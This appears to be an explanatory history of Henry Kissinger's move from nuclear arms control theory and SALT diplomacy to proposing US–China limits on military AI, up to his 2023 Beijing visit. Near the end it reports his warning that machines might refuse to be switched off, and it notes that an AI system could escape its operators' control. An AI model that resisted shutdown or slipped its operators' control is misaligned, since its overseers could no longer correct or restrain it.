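# Henry Kissinger's last-year effort to start US–China arms control on AI

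## Background: Kissinger, nuclear strategy and the origins of arms control

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was a German-born American scholar and diplomat who served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser from 1969 to 1975 and as secretary of state from 1973 to 1977. Before entering government, he taught at Harvard and wrote about nuclear strategy. In office, he negotiated the first agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. In his nineties he turned to artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2023, aged 100, he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing. That October, a few weeks before he died, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison proposed that the United States and China agree on limits to the most dangerous uses of AI. They made the proposal in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* (Kissinger and Allison,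 2023). They drew lessons from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union expected to remain enemies but still found limits that suited them both. Kissinger had been arguing about arms limits since the 1950s and had changed his mind more than once.

### Deterrence, arms control and verification

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm greater than any gain. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pointed out that the practice is very old in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. His examples were the Roman legions, which deterred invaders, and a policeman on his beat, who deters some crime. Nuclear weapons made the failure of deterrence much deadlier. Brennan cited an analysis from congressional hearings in 1959 that estimated 50 million deaths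 from an attack on the United States with 263 bombs. The enemy also has to believe the threat, and a government may not carry it out if it would suffer the same destruction in return.

A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war and aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Around 1960, American strategists worried that bombers on open airfields would not survive to retaliate. In a crisis, an opponent would want to hit them by surprise, and their owner, knowing this, would want to use them early. The remedy was to put missiles under concrete or hide them in submarines. When each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, both are in a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD), whether or not either government wants it. Assured destruction was also American doctrine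 for a time, which the Norwegian historian Olav Njolstad dates from 1964 to 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union were moving into the condition of MAD well before that doctrine ended. Kissinger and Allison cite a 1962 American intelligence estimate that even after a successful first strike on the Soviet Union, Soviet retaliation might have killed 62 million Americans.

Arms control means limits that rivals accept on weapons or their use, while remaining rivals, to make war less likely or less destructive. Disarmament, by contrast, treats the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself. Brennan noted that an arms control agreement may cut forces but does not have to. It could leave numbers alone and ban a kind of test, or even allow more of certain weapons if that made both sides safer. He also did not require a signed text. His examples ranged from the treaty that kept weapons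 out of Antarctica, then the only such agreement that Washington and Moscow had both formally joined, to the unspoken restraint that kept poison gas out of the fighting in the Second World War.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Much of what rivals can agree to depends on it, because neither will give up a weapon based only on the other's promise.

### The argument of 1957

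In 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced a doctrine known as massive retaliation, under which it might answer Communist aggression anywhere with nuclear weapons. Kissinger came to the subject almost by accident. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled debating nuclear strategy with a Harvard colleague "in the way amateurs do". The colleague passed Kissinger's notes to *Foreign Affairs*, which printed them, and this led the magazine's publisher, the Council on Foreign Relations, to make him director of a study group. Gordon Dean chaired the group, and its members included McGeorge Bundy, General James Gavin and Paul Nitze, according to Michael Krepon's 2010 post *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Kissinger's book of the same title came out in the summer of 1957.

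An anonymous condensation, *Extracts from "Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy"*, summarizes the argument page by page. Kissinger began by observing that the more destructive weapons become, the less willing any government is to use them. If Washington had prepared no response except all-out war, Soviet leaders could keep each of their moves too small to justify it. The growth of the Soviet bomber force made the problem worse, because an all-out war would now leave even the stronger side in ruins. American leaders would have to choose between Armageddon and a series of defeats without war. They might still threaten all-out war as a deterrent, but they would be reluctant to carry out the threat, and Moscow would know this. A later TIME profile, *Kissinger*, quotes his shorter version of the argument, "It does not make sense to threaten suicide in order to prevent eventual death."

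Kissinger's account somewhat oversimplifies the rationale for massive retaliation. According to a Hoover Institution note on the book, Eisenhower had aimed to keep the United States out of conflicts on the edges of the Soviet empire, while Kissinger advised helping allies resist locally. Later administrations took Kissinger's advice, and on that reading the Vietnam War was among the harmful consequences of following it.

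Kissinger wanted the United States to be able to fight limited wars. He defined a limited war as one fought for a specific political aim, in which each side tries to persuade the other that the thing in dispute is not worth the losses, rather than to leave it defenseless as in all-out war. Since both sides dread all-out war, both have a reason to keep the fighting small, so long as neither threatens the other's survival. The large retaliatory force serves as a shield, held in reserve for a war in which national survival is at stake.

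He then applied this to nuclear weapons, in the chapters that made him notorious. Limited nuclear war means using nuclear weapons for restricted aims without an all-out exchange. Kissinger imagined small, self-contained units, moving largely by air and operating in one another's territory without a fixed front. Such a battlefield would offer few targets for very large bombs, and cities and airfields would no longer be the most suitable targets, so the destruction might be much less than people feared. Governments could help by declaring certain targets off limits, such as strategic bomber bases, or towns above a certain size or beyond a certain distance from the battle. Diplomats would keep talking throughout, to warn of the consequences of widening the war and to offer terms. He saw that the scheme depended on diplomacy keeping pace with the weapons.

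Kissinger was cool toward disarmament. He thought smaller stockpiles would push each side toward a few very large bombs, and that the inspection schemes then proposed would hardly reduce the risk of surprise attack. He preferred that negotiators work on making a war less terrible if it came. Krepon's post quotes Kissinger's hope that the disarmament talks might win "a measure of acceptance" of limited war from the Soviet side. His position differed from what others meant by arms control three years later, but both included the idea that enemies who agree on nothing else share an interest in avoiding all-out war and can bargain on that basis.

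The book made Kissinger a public figure at 34. History News Network's *Henry Kissinger in the 1950s backed the use of tactical nukes* describes a front-page *New York Times* story from that summer about the idea of a "little" nuclear war.

### The critics, and how far he retreated

Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, reviewed *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* for the *American Political Science Review* (1958). He welcomed its attempt to reunite military and political thinking but doubted that anyone could meet the conditions for a limited nuclear war. Gyamba (2026), in *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away*, describes Morgenthau's two conditions. The fighting would have to take place in large, thinly populated spaces, because otherwise the victims could not tell a limited strike from an attack on their cities. Political and military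 leaders on both sides would also need unfailing skill and self-restraint in a war that would develop its own dynamics. Central Europe, where the war was most likely to break out, was too densely populated to meet the first condition, and no government could guarantee the second.

William Kaufmann made a different criticism in *World Politics* in 1958. He complained that Kissinger had nowhere considered "domestic and foreign attitudes" toward nuclear weapons, as if a firm stand by Washington could dispel the fears that fallout and testing had aroused. In 1960, Brennan gave the most concrete statement of the escalation problem, which is that nothing between smaller and larger nuclear weapons marks a place to stop. He wrote that if one side gained an advantage with ten-ton weapons, its opponent would wipe out that advantage with ten-kiloton ones.

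Kissinger's own essay in the *Daedalus* issue, "Limited War: Conventional or Nuclear? A Reappraisal", says that he had earlier "advocated a nuclear strategy" and explains why he now put more emphasis on conventional forces. Fifteen years into the nuclear age, nobody could agree on what a limited nuclear war was. The Air Force thought of controlling a defined air space, the Army of destroying communications centers, and the Navy of knocking out ports. The services usually settled such disputes by letting each hit what it wanted, and the combined result might look much the same as all-out war. Meanwhile the Soviet Union had acquired many nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, so the West could no longer make up for its smaller armies with small nuclear warheads. Diplomats at every arms control conference had also treated nuclear weapons as a separate category, which made it politically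 harder to use even the smallest.

The essay argues that adversaries in the middle of a war cannot explain themselves at length, so they need a boundary that both already recognize. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is familiar, and therefore easier to hold than any line between small nuclear weapons and large ones. In 1957 Kissinger had hoped that governments could invent and announce such distinctions, but by 1960 he thought that in practice neither side would know what limits the other was observing.

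Kissinger still thought the United States needed the means to fight a limited nuclear war, which he preferred to an all-out one. But he wanted conventional forces strong enough to make nuclear defense the last recourse, and separate nuclear commands so that a hard-pressed officer could not use a nuclear weapon on his own judgment. He also opposed a formal promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because it would be worthless if the Soviet Union did not believe it and might tempt the Soviets to attack with conventional forces if they did. He suggested that "conventional rearmament" might be the route to nuclear arms control.

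The essay became part of *The Necessity for Choice* (1961), which devotes 77 pages to arms control and disarmament. In *Realism and Thermonuclear Paranoia*, a review in Harvard's student newspaper, Walton (1961) identified the book's central idea, that an agreement works if each side has its own reason to comply and there is confidence, "not in the other side but in the control arrangement". Total disarmament fails this test because a country that hid even a few bombs would gain enormously. Where both sides keep large forces, only large-scale cheating brings an advantage, and it is easier to detect. Walton was less impressed by the concrete proposals. Kissinger himself expected the Soviet Union to derisively reject the best plan he could devise for Central Europe. That October, Kissinger told a Boston television audience that the United States should try for disarmament but must have the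 courage to continue the arms race if no responsible agreement came. The Harvard Crimson (1961) reported him saying that disarming without Soviet guarantees would be "a form of surrender".

The documents do not support Gyamba's claim that Kissinger moved away from limited nuclear war once he entered government. Days after the inauguration in 1969, he and Nixon heard a briefing on the nuclear war plan, which gave the president five basic options, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*. Kissinger thought a threat based on so few options was not believable, for much the same reason as in 1957. He later asked Nixon to approve what a memorandum in the Federation of American Scientists' *"Too Mild a Nuclear Option"?* describes as "a broad range of limited options" for ending a war at the lowest feasible level of conflict, and Nixon did so in January 1974.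 Between 1969 and 1974, Kissinger also negotiated the first treaty limits on nuclear forces. He seems to have regarded arms control as compatible with planning for limited nuclear war.

### The Cambridge seminars

Kissinger returned to this period when he began looking for a way to think about AI. In *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, a 2021 interview with TIME, he recalled that concerned professors at Harvard, MIT and Caltech had met most Saturday afternoons to ask what should be done about nuclear weapons, and "came up with the arms-control idea". He wanted similar small groups for AI.

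The written record supports Kissinger's account in outline but corrects some details. Kissinger placed the meetings in his time as a graduate student, which ended in 1954. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, in his foreword to the *Daedalus* issue, dated the Boston-area seminars to the two years before the autumn of 1960, when Kissinger was associate director of Harvard's Center for International Affairs. Wiesner wrote that the groups wanted a publication because they had almost nothing to read. He thought this was because hardly anyone had done the work, not because of secrecy, since military secrets leaked into print all the time. Gerald Holton, the journal's editor, judged that a collection of this quality would have been impossible a year earlier.

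On 20 and 21 May 1960, most of the contributors met privately with about forty other specialists at the Academy's house to review the drafts. Kissinger sat on the editorial board and wrote one of the papers. A summer study followed in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2012) lists Brennan, Wiesner, the economist Thomas Schelling, his younger colleague Morton Halperin and the physicist Hans Bethe among those present. It traces two founding books of the field to that summer, Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* and Brennan's expanded version of the *Daedalus* papers. The list is incomplete and does not include Kissinger. He belonged to this circle and contributed to it, but the core of the theory owes more to Schelling. In the same period, scientists and humanists at Caltech held weekly seminars with visiting experts on defense and disarmament.

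The new idea was that a country can be safer when its enemy feels safer. Brennan quoted Schelling's summary of what strategists had learned about threats, including that too great a capacity for surprise attack may induce the other side to strike first. A government that accepts this has a selfish reason not to threaten the enemy's retaliatory force, and even to limit some of its own weapons. The goal of negotiation then becomes stability, which depends much more on what kinds of weapons each side has and how well they would survive an attack than on how many there are.

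Some contributors to the volume disagreed. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, doubted that arms control could come before openness, and wrote that full openness would require Russia to stop being a police state. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament.

Governments had been trying to negotiate over nuclear weapons since 1946, though Kissinger's recollection might suggest that the professors started the effort. The professors supplied a theory of which agreements were worth having, then took it into government and to Moscow. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Halperin joined Kissinger in the Nixon administration as a consultant in 1969, according to a critical history of the Center in The Harvard Crimson, which complained that the Center's scholars had worked within the limits of American arms policy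 all along. From 1961 several of the same people organized a Soviet-American Disarmament Study, which the chemist Paul Doty chaired from 1963 until it ended in 1975, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide *RG XXI-B*. The study was an early case of what diplomats now call Track II, unofficial talks between experts and former officials, as opposed to Track I talks between governments.

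Despite what the Harvard–MIT Arms Control Seminar had achieved, five of its members, including Schelling, said in Burns (1974), *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War*, that nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the superpowers abandoned the arms race and promoted nonproliferation worldwide. No nuclear war occurred in that period.

### From the Baruch Plan to SALT

The earliest American proposal was also the most ambitious. In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, concluded that only an international authority with sole possession of atomic weapons could prevent an arms race. The United States would hand over its bombs and its knowledge, and all other countries would give up the right to build their own. The financier Bernard Baruch took the plan to the United Nations and added the condition that no country could veto the punishment of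 violators. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before they discussed inspection, but the United States wanted inspection in place before it gave up anything. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Kissinger and Allison class the plan with schemes that failed because they asked leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. That is fair, although the dispute over who should move first would probably have defeated a more modest plan too.

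The two governments reached agreement after they narrowed their goal. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kissinger and Allison say it was meant to protect against radioactive fallout. Another advantage was that each side could detect such explosions from far away. Underground tests remained legal because seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspectors to admit. The superpowers continued testing underground for almost three decades.

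The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 rested on Washington and Moscow's shared interest in nonproliferation, which means keeping a weapon or technology from spreading to more states or to groups outside state control. In the *Daedalus* issue, Doty reported an estimate that twelve countries, including France, could soon start successful nuclear weapons programs and that eight more could follow soon after. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five states that had already tested a bomb promised to help with civilian nuclear power and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Kissinger and Allison call this perhaps the most consequential result of the period, and count 186 countries that have renounced nuclear arsenals and nine that have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined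 the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003.

How much of this the treaty caused is debatable. Doty had already observed in 1960 that a few bombs would give most smaller countries little security against a superpower. Alliances offered many of them an alternative to building their own. Many governments were reluctant to build bombs anyway, but the treaty obliged them not to and let inspectors check that they complied.

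Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals took longer. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969, when the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. Kissinger conducted much of the bargaining himself through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, each side agreed not to defend its whole territory against missiles. A country with a good national defense might hope to strike first and shoot down its opponent's weakened second strike, so the opponent would build more missiles or fire sooner. By signing the treaty, both governments accepted MAD and left themselves open to retaliation. The second document, a five-year Interim Agreement usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers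 at those in service or under construction, but allowed some old launchers to be replaced by new ones on submarines.

| Limits of 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, upper limit | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, upper limit | 44 | 62 |
| Missile-defense interceptors | 100 at each of two sites | 100 at each of two sites |

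A 1974 protocol cut each side's permitted missile-defense sites to one. The Interim Agreement's higher limits for Soviet missiles drew fierce criticism in Washington, but the agreement did not cover bombers or count warheads, and the United States led in both.

Each government could check the other's compliance without inspectors, using what the agreements called "national technical means", mainly photographic satellites, which the United States had flown since 1960. This worked because the negotiators had chosen to limit objects that satellites could see and count. A missile silo is a large hole with a heavy lid and an access road, and takes many months to build, while a missile submarine spends a long time in a shipyard. The parties also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and they set up a Standing Consultative Commission where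 each could raise suspicions in private.

### The warheads that SALT left out

In August 1968 the United States first tested multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each with its own target. A camera could not see inside a missile's nose cone to count the warheads. MIRVs also upset the balance that the ABM Treaty was meant to protect. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy missile he destroys, so he gains no advantage. If each missile carries several warheads, a few missiles can threaten many silos, and the side that fires first gains an advantage.

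For a short period, a ban on MIRVs might have worked. Satellites, radars and ships could observe flight tests, and no military would rely on MIRVs it had never tested, so a test ban would have been fairly easy to verify as long as neither side had finished testing. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a mutual halt to deployment. At the talks that month, the United States offered to ban both testing and deployment but asked for inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing. This would have let it catch up, and nobody could have verified compliance. Neither side pressed the matter. The Nixon administration saw MIRVs as insurance against a Soviet missile defense and a way to offset the growing number of Soviet launchers, and it began deploying them in June 1970.

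The Soviet Union tested its own multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) in 1973 and deployed them soon afterward, on missiles that were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. American planners worried for the rest of the decade about the safety of their missile silos. In a briefing for reporters in December 1974, Kissinger said of the decisions of 1969 and 1970, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". His admission leaves open whether Moscow would have accepted a ban. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed a ban on land-based MIRVs in 1993, but it never took effect.

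### The appeal of 2007

Kissinger's late turn toward abolition may have begun earlier than the public record shows. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general in the Chinese army, told a memorial dinner in Beijing that she had asked him in 1999 whether nuclear deterrence still mattered. According to the version published by CISS (2024), a security studies center at Tsinghua University, he answered that nuclear weapons had helped keep the peace and still did, but that the world must eventually ban and destroy them. She was speaking 25 years later and in tribute, so the wording deserves some caution.

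On 4 January 2007, Kissinger, former secretary of state George Shultz, former secretary of defense William Perry and former senator Sam Nunn published "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons" in the *Wall Street Journal*. They called on the United States to lead other nuclear states toward abolition. They proposed longer warning times for deployed weapons, deep cuts in all arsenals, ratification of a complete test ban, better security for nuclear materials and an end to producing them for bombs. As Gyamba explains it, they reasoned that deterrence had worked between two cautious governments with much to lose but would not work on terrorists.

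The four wrote in the article that deterrence remained relevant between states, but that relying on nuclear weapons for it was becoming more hazardous and less effective. Gyamba goes further, calling this a categorical reversal and saying that it made deterrence obsolete. The goal was disarmament, which Kissinger had treated with suspicion in 1957 and 1961, but most of the steps were arms control of the kind he had practiced in office. In another article, in January 2010, the four urged Washington to spend more on its weapons laboratories so that the American arsenal would stay safe and reliable for as long as the country needed one.

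## From nuclear weapons to AI, 2016 to spring 2023

### A lecture he nearly missed

Kissinger's interest in AI began by chance at the Bilderberg conference, an annual private gathering of European and North American politicians, executives and academics. He meant to skip a session on AI, but Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in, as Kissinger recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* in 2021. The speaker described a computer program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the champions.

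TIME dates the lecture to 2016, but it probably took place in June 2015. Kissinger wrote in 2018 that he had heard it three years earlier, and that AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players in the months that followed. AlphaGo beat one of them, Lee Sedol, in March 2016, before that year's conference met in June. The organizers listed AI as a topic in 2015, according to DW, and Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it’s Bilderberg time* named both Kissinger and Schmidt among the guests.

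With Schmidt's help, Kissinger organized small informal seminars on AI. Then, in his 2018 *Atlantic* essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*, he worried that an AI system might misread instructions because it lacked their context, change how people think, or reach correct answers it could not explain. He asked the US government to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. The essay does not mention China or arms control. Kissinger even complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effect on human life.

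Kissinger had turned to security by 5 November 2019, when he spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and Schmidt chaired. Gizmodo's *Henry Kissinger Warns That AI Will Fundamentally Alter Human Consciousness* reported his remarks. He warned about secrecy. He said a government cannot "put on the table" an AI capability as it can a missile, and the victim of an attack might not know for some time who was responsible. Both problems undermine deterrence, because the enemy must know about a threat to be deterred by it and the victim must be able to identify the attacker. Kissinger said that strategists would have to "rethink the element of arms control". He asked how countries could build restraint into the use of such weapons but did not suggest an answer.

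### An agenda for Washington and Beijing

After Joe Biden's election in November 2020, Kissinger proposed that each president choose someone he trusted to stay in contact with the other side, as Caixin Global (2020) reported. That proposal covered the relationship as a whole. In spring 2021 he applied similar thinking to AI in an interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*, which Zheng described in *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*. He warned of an all-out high-tech conflict between the two countries and said that even if each could theoretically win, they should limit the conflict "by some kind of understanding". He also wanted the United States to keep up its performance in AI and maintain an adequate defense. This was arms control in the Cold War sense, but he did not say what the understanding should cover.

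Kissinger, Schmidt and the MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher published *The Age of AI* later that year. They argued that rivals should discuss AI weapons while each still knew little about the other's capabilities. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* quotes a passage from the book saying that the rivals' leaders should be ready to "speak with one another regularly". Kissinger explained the urgency in an interview for the *Financial Times* column *US and China must heed Kissinger’s stark warnings*. Neither country knew enough about AI to tell whether China was ahead, or what China could do if it were. No spy plane could photograph China's AI, and the two governments had no plans for a formal dialogue.

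The same ignorance makes an agreement harder to reach. The SALT negotiators could limit missile silos because each side had already counted the other's by satellite. The American and Chinese governments would have to start talks on AI to learn what there was to limit.

Kissinger returned to this contrast at the Council on Foreign Relations on 20 December 2021. Nuclear technology, he said, "was large and could be counted". He recalled the Cambridge seminars and complained that the United States had nothing like them for AI, and had "not even the beginning" of a discussion with China about possible restraints. Schmidt mainly feared that a computer would start a war by mistake, because an attack might leave no time for a human decision. Kissinger agreed that the two countries had to avoid "automatic war". He wanted a national group of leading figures to study the problem, and a dialogue with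 Beijing. But he also saw that warning an adversary about a danger might teach it something it had not yet developed. He had no solution beyond urging both sides to establish "a baseline of information" quickly. When the moderator asked whether China's leaders were open to such talks, he said he did not know.

Kissinger addressed a forum at Washington National Cathedral on 16 November 2022, by video link or in a recording (accounts differ). The columnist David Ignatius reports in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that he described AI as the new frontier of arms control. Without limits, Kissinger said, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". He imagined Biden telling Xi that their decisions could destroy the world, that neither could gain a one-sided advantage, and that their first principle should therefore be never to wage a high-tech war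 on one another. Each government would then create a small institution to inform its leader about the dangers, and the two institutions might stay in touch about how to reduce them.

Like the promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which Kissinger had opposed in 1960, the principle is useless unless the other side believes it. It is also less clear what would break this principle than what would break the nuclear promise, since modern armed forces depend on advanced technology for almost everything they do. The small institutions were more practical because they could begin work before the two sides trusted each other or agreed on definitions, but it was unclear whether Beijing would want them. Ignatius pointed out that China had long resisted nuclear arms control of the kind Kissinger negotiated with Moscow, and that American officials expected it to refuse until its arsenal matched those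 of the United States and Russia.

Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, spoke at the same forum and shared Kissinger's concern about AI. However, her remarks reported in The Georgetowner's *Man, Machine, and God* (2023) are about competing with China in technology and values.

### Relations at the start of 2023

While Kissinger was proposing new channels between the two governments, China cut off several existing ones. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. China held large military exercises around the island and cancelled talks between senior commanders, defense policy talks and meetings on safety at sea.

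On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that required American companies to get a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips. They were unlikely to get one. The Trump administration had already restricted China's access to the machines that print the finest chips with ultraviolet light, and the Dutch had enforced the ban, according to WVXU (2022). The Commerce Department said China was using such technology to make faster military decisions, among other things. Washington therefore shared one of Kissinger's worries, but it tried to keep the technology from China instead of negotiating over its use.

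Biden and Xi tried to steady relations when they met in Bali on 14 November, two days before the cathedral forum. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to follow up in Beijing in February, but he postponed the trip when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather craft blown off course. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to telephone his Chinese counterpart afterward, but the Chinese side declined the call. Because the balloon moved slowly, American officials had days to decide what to do about it, whereas Kissinger worried about crises that would leave them minutes or less.

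### The interviews of May 2023

Kissinger gave two long interviews in the weeks before his hundredth birthday. CBS broadcast the shorter one, with Ted Koppel, on 7 May. Koppel suggested that human control of AI, which Washington said it would always insist on, was impossible in practice. Kissinger called human control "a highly desirable objective" but said that AI's speed would make it difficult in a crisis. They discussed a wartime case in which an AI system recommends something the president and his advisers consider horrifyingly unwise. According to the excerpt in *Henry Kissinger On A Potential Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2023), Kissinger said the president and his advisers could not double-check the advice, because nobody could review everything the machine had learned.

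Kissinger told Koppel that he was trying to do "what I did with respect to nuclear weapons", which was to call attention to their importance. Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*, takes this as a call for governments to account for the hazards, and likens it to years of campaigning against nuclear proliferation. That reading is generous. Kissinger first drew attention to nuclear weapons by explaining how to fight with them, and in the exchange about AI he asked governments for nothing specific. He also conceded that people could develop plausible theories of how to win earlier arms races, whereas AI was "a totally new problem intellectually".

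He was much more specific in The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), which took place over two days in late April and appeared on 17 May. He began with the danger of war between the United States and China, most likely over Taiwan. He compared their position to that of the European powers before the First World War, when neither side had much room for concessions. He thought AI made the danger worse because nobody fully knew what the new weapons would do, and he expected the technology to become increasingly dangerous within five years.

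Kissinger wanted the two presidents to agree that their own countries were the greatest danger to peace, and to talk less provocatively about Taiwan. Each would appoint a small group of advisers with rapid access to the other group, and the presidents would meet once or twice a year to review their work. This was largely his 2020 proposal, with the small institutions from 2022 added. For the American side he suggested William Burns, then director of the CIA, along with an academic and someone from technology, such as Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

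The advisers' work would include "baby steps towards arms control", in which each side would show the other "controllable material about new capabilities". Kissinger said he had learned in office that negotiations were useful partly because each side found out about the other's forces and thinking. He also recalled how hard this could be. When he began describing weapons at a meeting with Brezhnev, the Soviet minister of production became so agitated that his colleagues took him out of the room. They brought him back, but he became agitated again when Kissinger resumed. Kissinger wondered afterward whether Gromyko, the foreign minister, had known what Soviet weapons could do.

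He expected opponents to object that China would learn more from such exchanges than it revealed. He answered that the attempt might fail and that the United States had to be strong enough to withstand failure, but that the alternative was worse.

### Which dangers two governments could limit

In these interviews Kissinger treated several dangers as one. He told The Economist both that machines might soon be able to "impose global pestilence" and that they might refuse to be switched off. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would help much more with some of these dangers than with others.

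Arms control could do most to reduce each side's ignorance of the other's capabilities. Before agreeing to any limits, the two governments could explain which military decisions they leave to machines and how they test those machines. They could also ask about incidents in private, as the United States and the Soviet Union could in the Standing Consultative Commission. The difficulty, which Kissinger raised in 2021, is that a detailed account of an AI system may help a rival copy or defeat it, whereas a country can reveal how many missiles it has without helping anyone build one. The exchanges would probably have to cover purposes and safeguards but leave out methods.

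The speed of decisions in a crisis is also a good subject for arms control, because neither government wants a war it did not choose. Kissinger described a vicious circle to TIME in 2021: an attack may come faster than people can analyze it, so the defender is tempted to automate the response, and the automatic system may then respond in a way its owner would not have chosen. Schmidt suggested mutual limits on how fast such systems run. These would be very hard to verify, since satellite images cannot show how much authority an officer has given to a computer, and a few lines of code could change that overnight. It would be easier to agree that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, because each government has reasons to want that whatever the other does. Schmidt's commission had already recommended, in March 2021, that Washington seek such a commitment from Beijing and Moscow.

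New means of mass killing are a harder case. The two countries could promise not to use AI to design diseases, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids such weapons. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining. The two governments also cannot make commitments for everyone else. Kissinger guessed that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, cost so much to build that there might be only ten in the world. If so, an agreement among their owners would achieve a great deal. If the capability spreads, the task becomes nonproliferation, which Washington and Beijing could lead but not accomplish alone.

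Arms control has least to offer against machines that escape human control. Kissinger told the cathedral audience that nuclear weapons, though destructive, could not start themselves or pick targets based on their own perception of danger. The Cold War agreements restrained governments and relied on each government's ability to restrain its own weapons. An American AI system could escape its operators' control even if China kept every promise. A treaty might ease the pressure to deploy systems before they are safe, and the two countries could warn each other about failures, but engineers would still have to find a way to keep the systems under control.

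## The July 2023 visit to Beijing and the last meetings with Chinese scholars

Kissinger was already considering a trip to Beijing when he gave his interviews in May 2023. A few days before his hundredth birthday, he spent two hours with a small group discussing whether he should go. The China scholar David Lampton recalls in *Reflections on Henry Kissinger* that Kissinger was mentally sharp but physically frail. He went two months later and met China's defense minister, its top diplomat and Xi Jinping on three successive days. Chinese news outlets reported that he and the diplomat talked about AI. Whether he raised the subject with Xi is much less certain.

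### How the trip came about

Kissinger's staff prepared the visit over several months, according to an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *Henry Kissinger’s ‘heart-to-heart’ talks with Xi Jinping in China*. President Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, was in Beijing the same week, and some observers wondered whether Kissinger had come to help reopen the defense talks that China had broken off. The source said the overlap was a coincidence, because Kissinger's team had planned the trip well before Kerry's was announced. It is unclear whether Kissinger or his hosts first suggested the trip. A second source told the newspaper that Kissinger was traveling as a private citizen and that the US government had not asked him to go.

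In the U.S. State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2023) of 18 July, spokesman Matthew Miller said that Chinese officials had told Secretary of State Antony Blinken about Kissinger's planned visit when Blinken was in Beijing in June. Miller said Kissinger had gone "under his own volition", as he had many times before.

When Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971 to arrange a visit by Nixon, Premier Zhou Enlai knew he was dealing with the president's representative. In 2023 Kissinger could describe how Americans might respond to a proposal, but he could not make or accept one on their behalf.

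### Three meetings in three days

Kissinger landed on Monday 17 July, according to the BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* (2023). Neither side had announced the visit. Most of what the public knows about his conversations comes from summaries by Chinese officials and state media, who chose which of his remarks to publish.

On 18 July Kissinger met the defense minister, Li Shangfu. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over a purchase of Russian arms. China was refusing talks between Li and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin while the sanctions stood, and had turned down a meeting between them in Singapore the month before. *Country's path of peaceful development boon for world* (Jiang, 2023) reports the Chinese defense ministry's account of the conversation, which does not mention AI. In that account, Li complained that some people in the United States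 had failed to move in the same direction as China. Kissinger said that neither country could afford to treat the other as an adversary, that a war would bring nothing meaningful to either people, and that the two militaries should communicate more. This was close to what US officials wanted to tell Li themselves.

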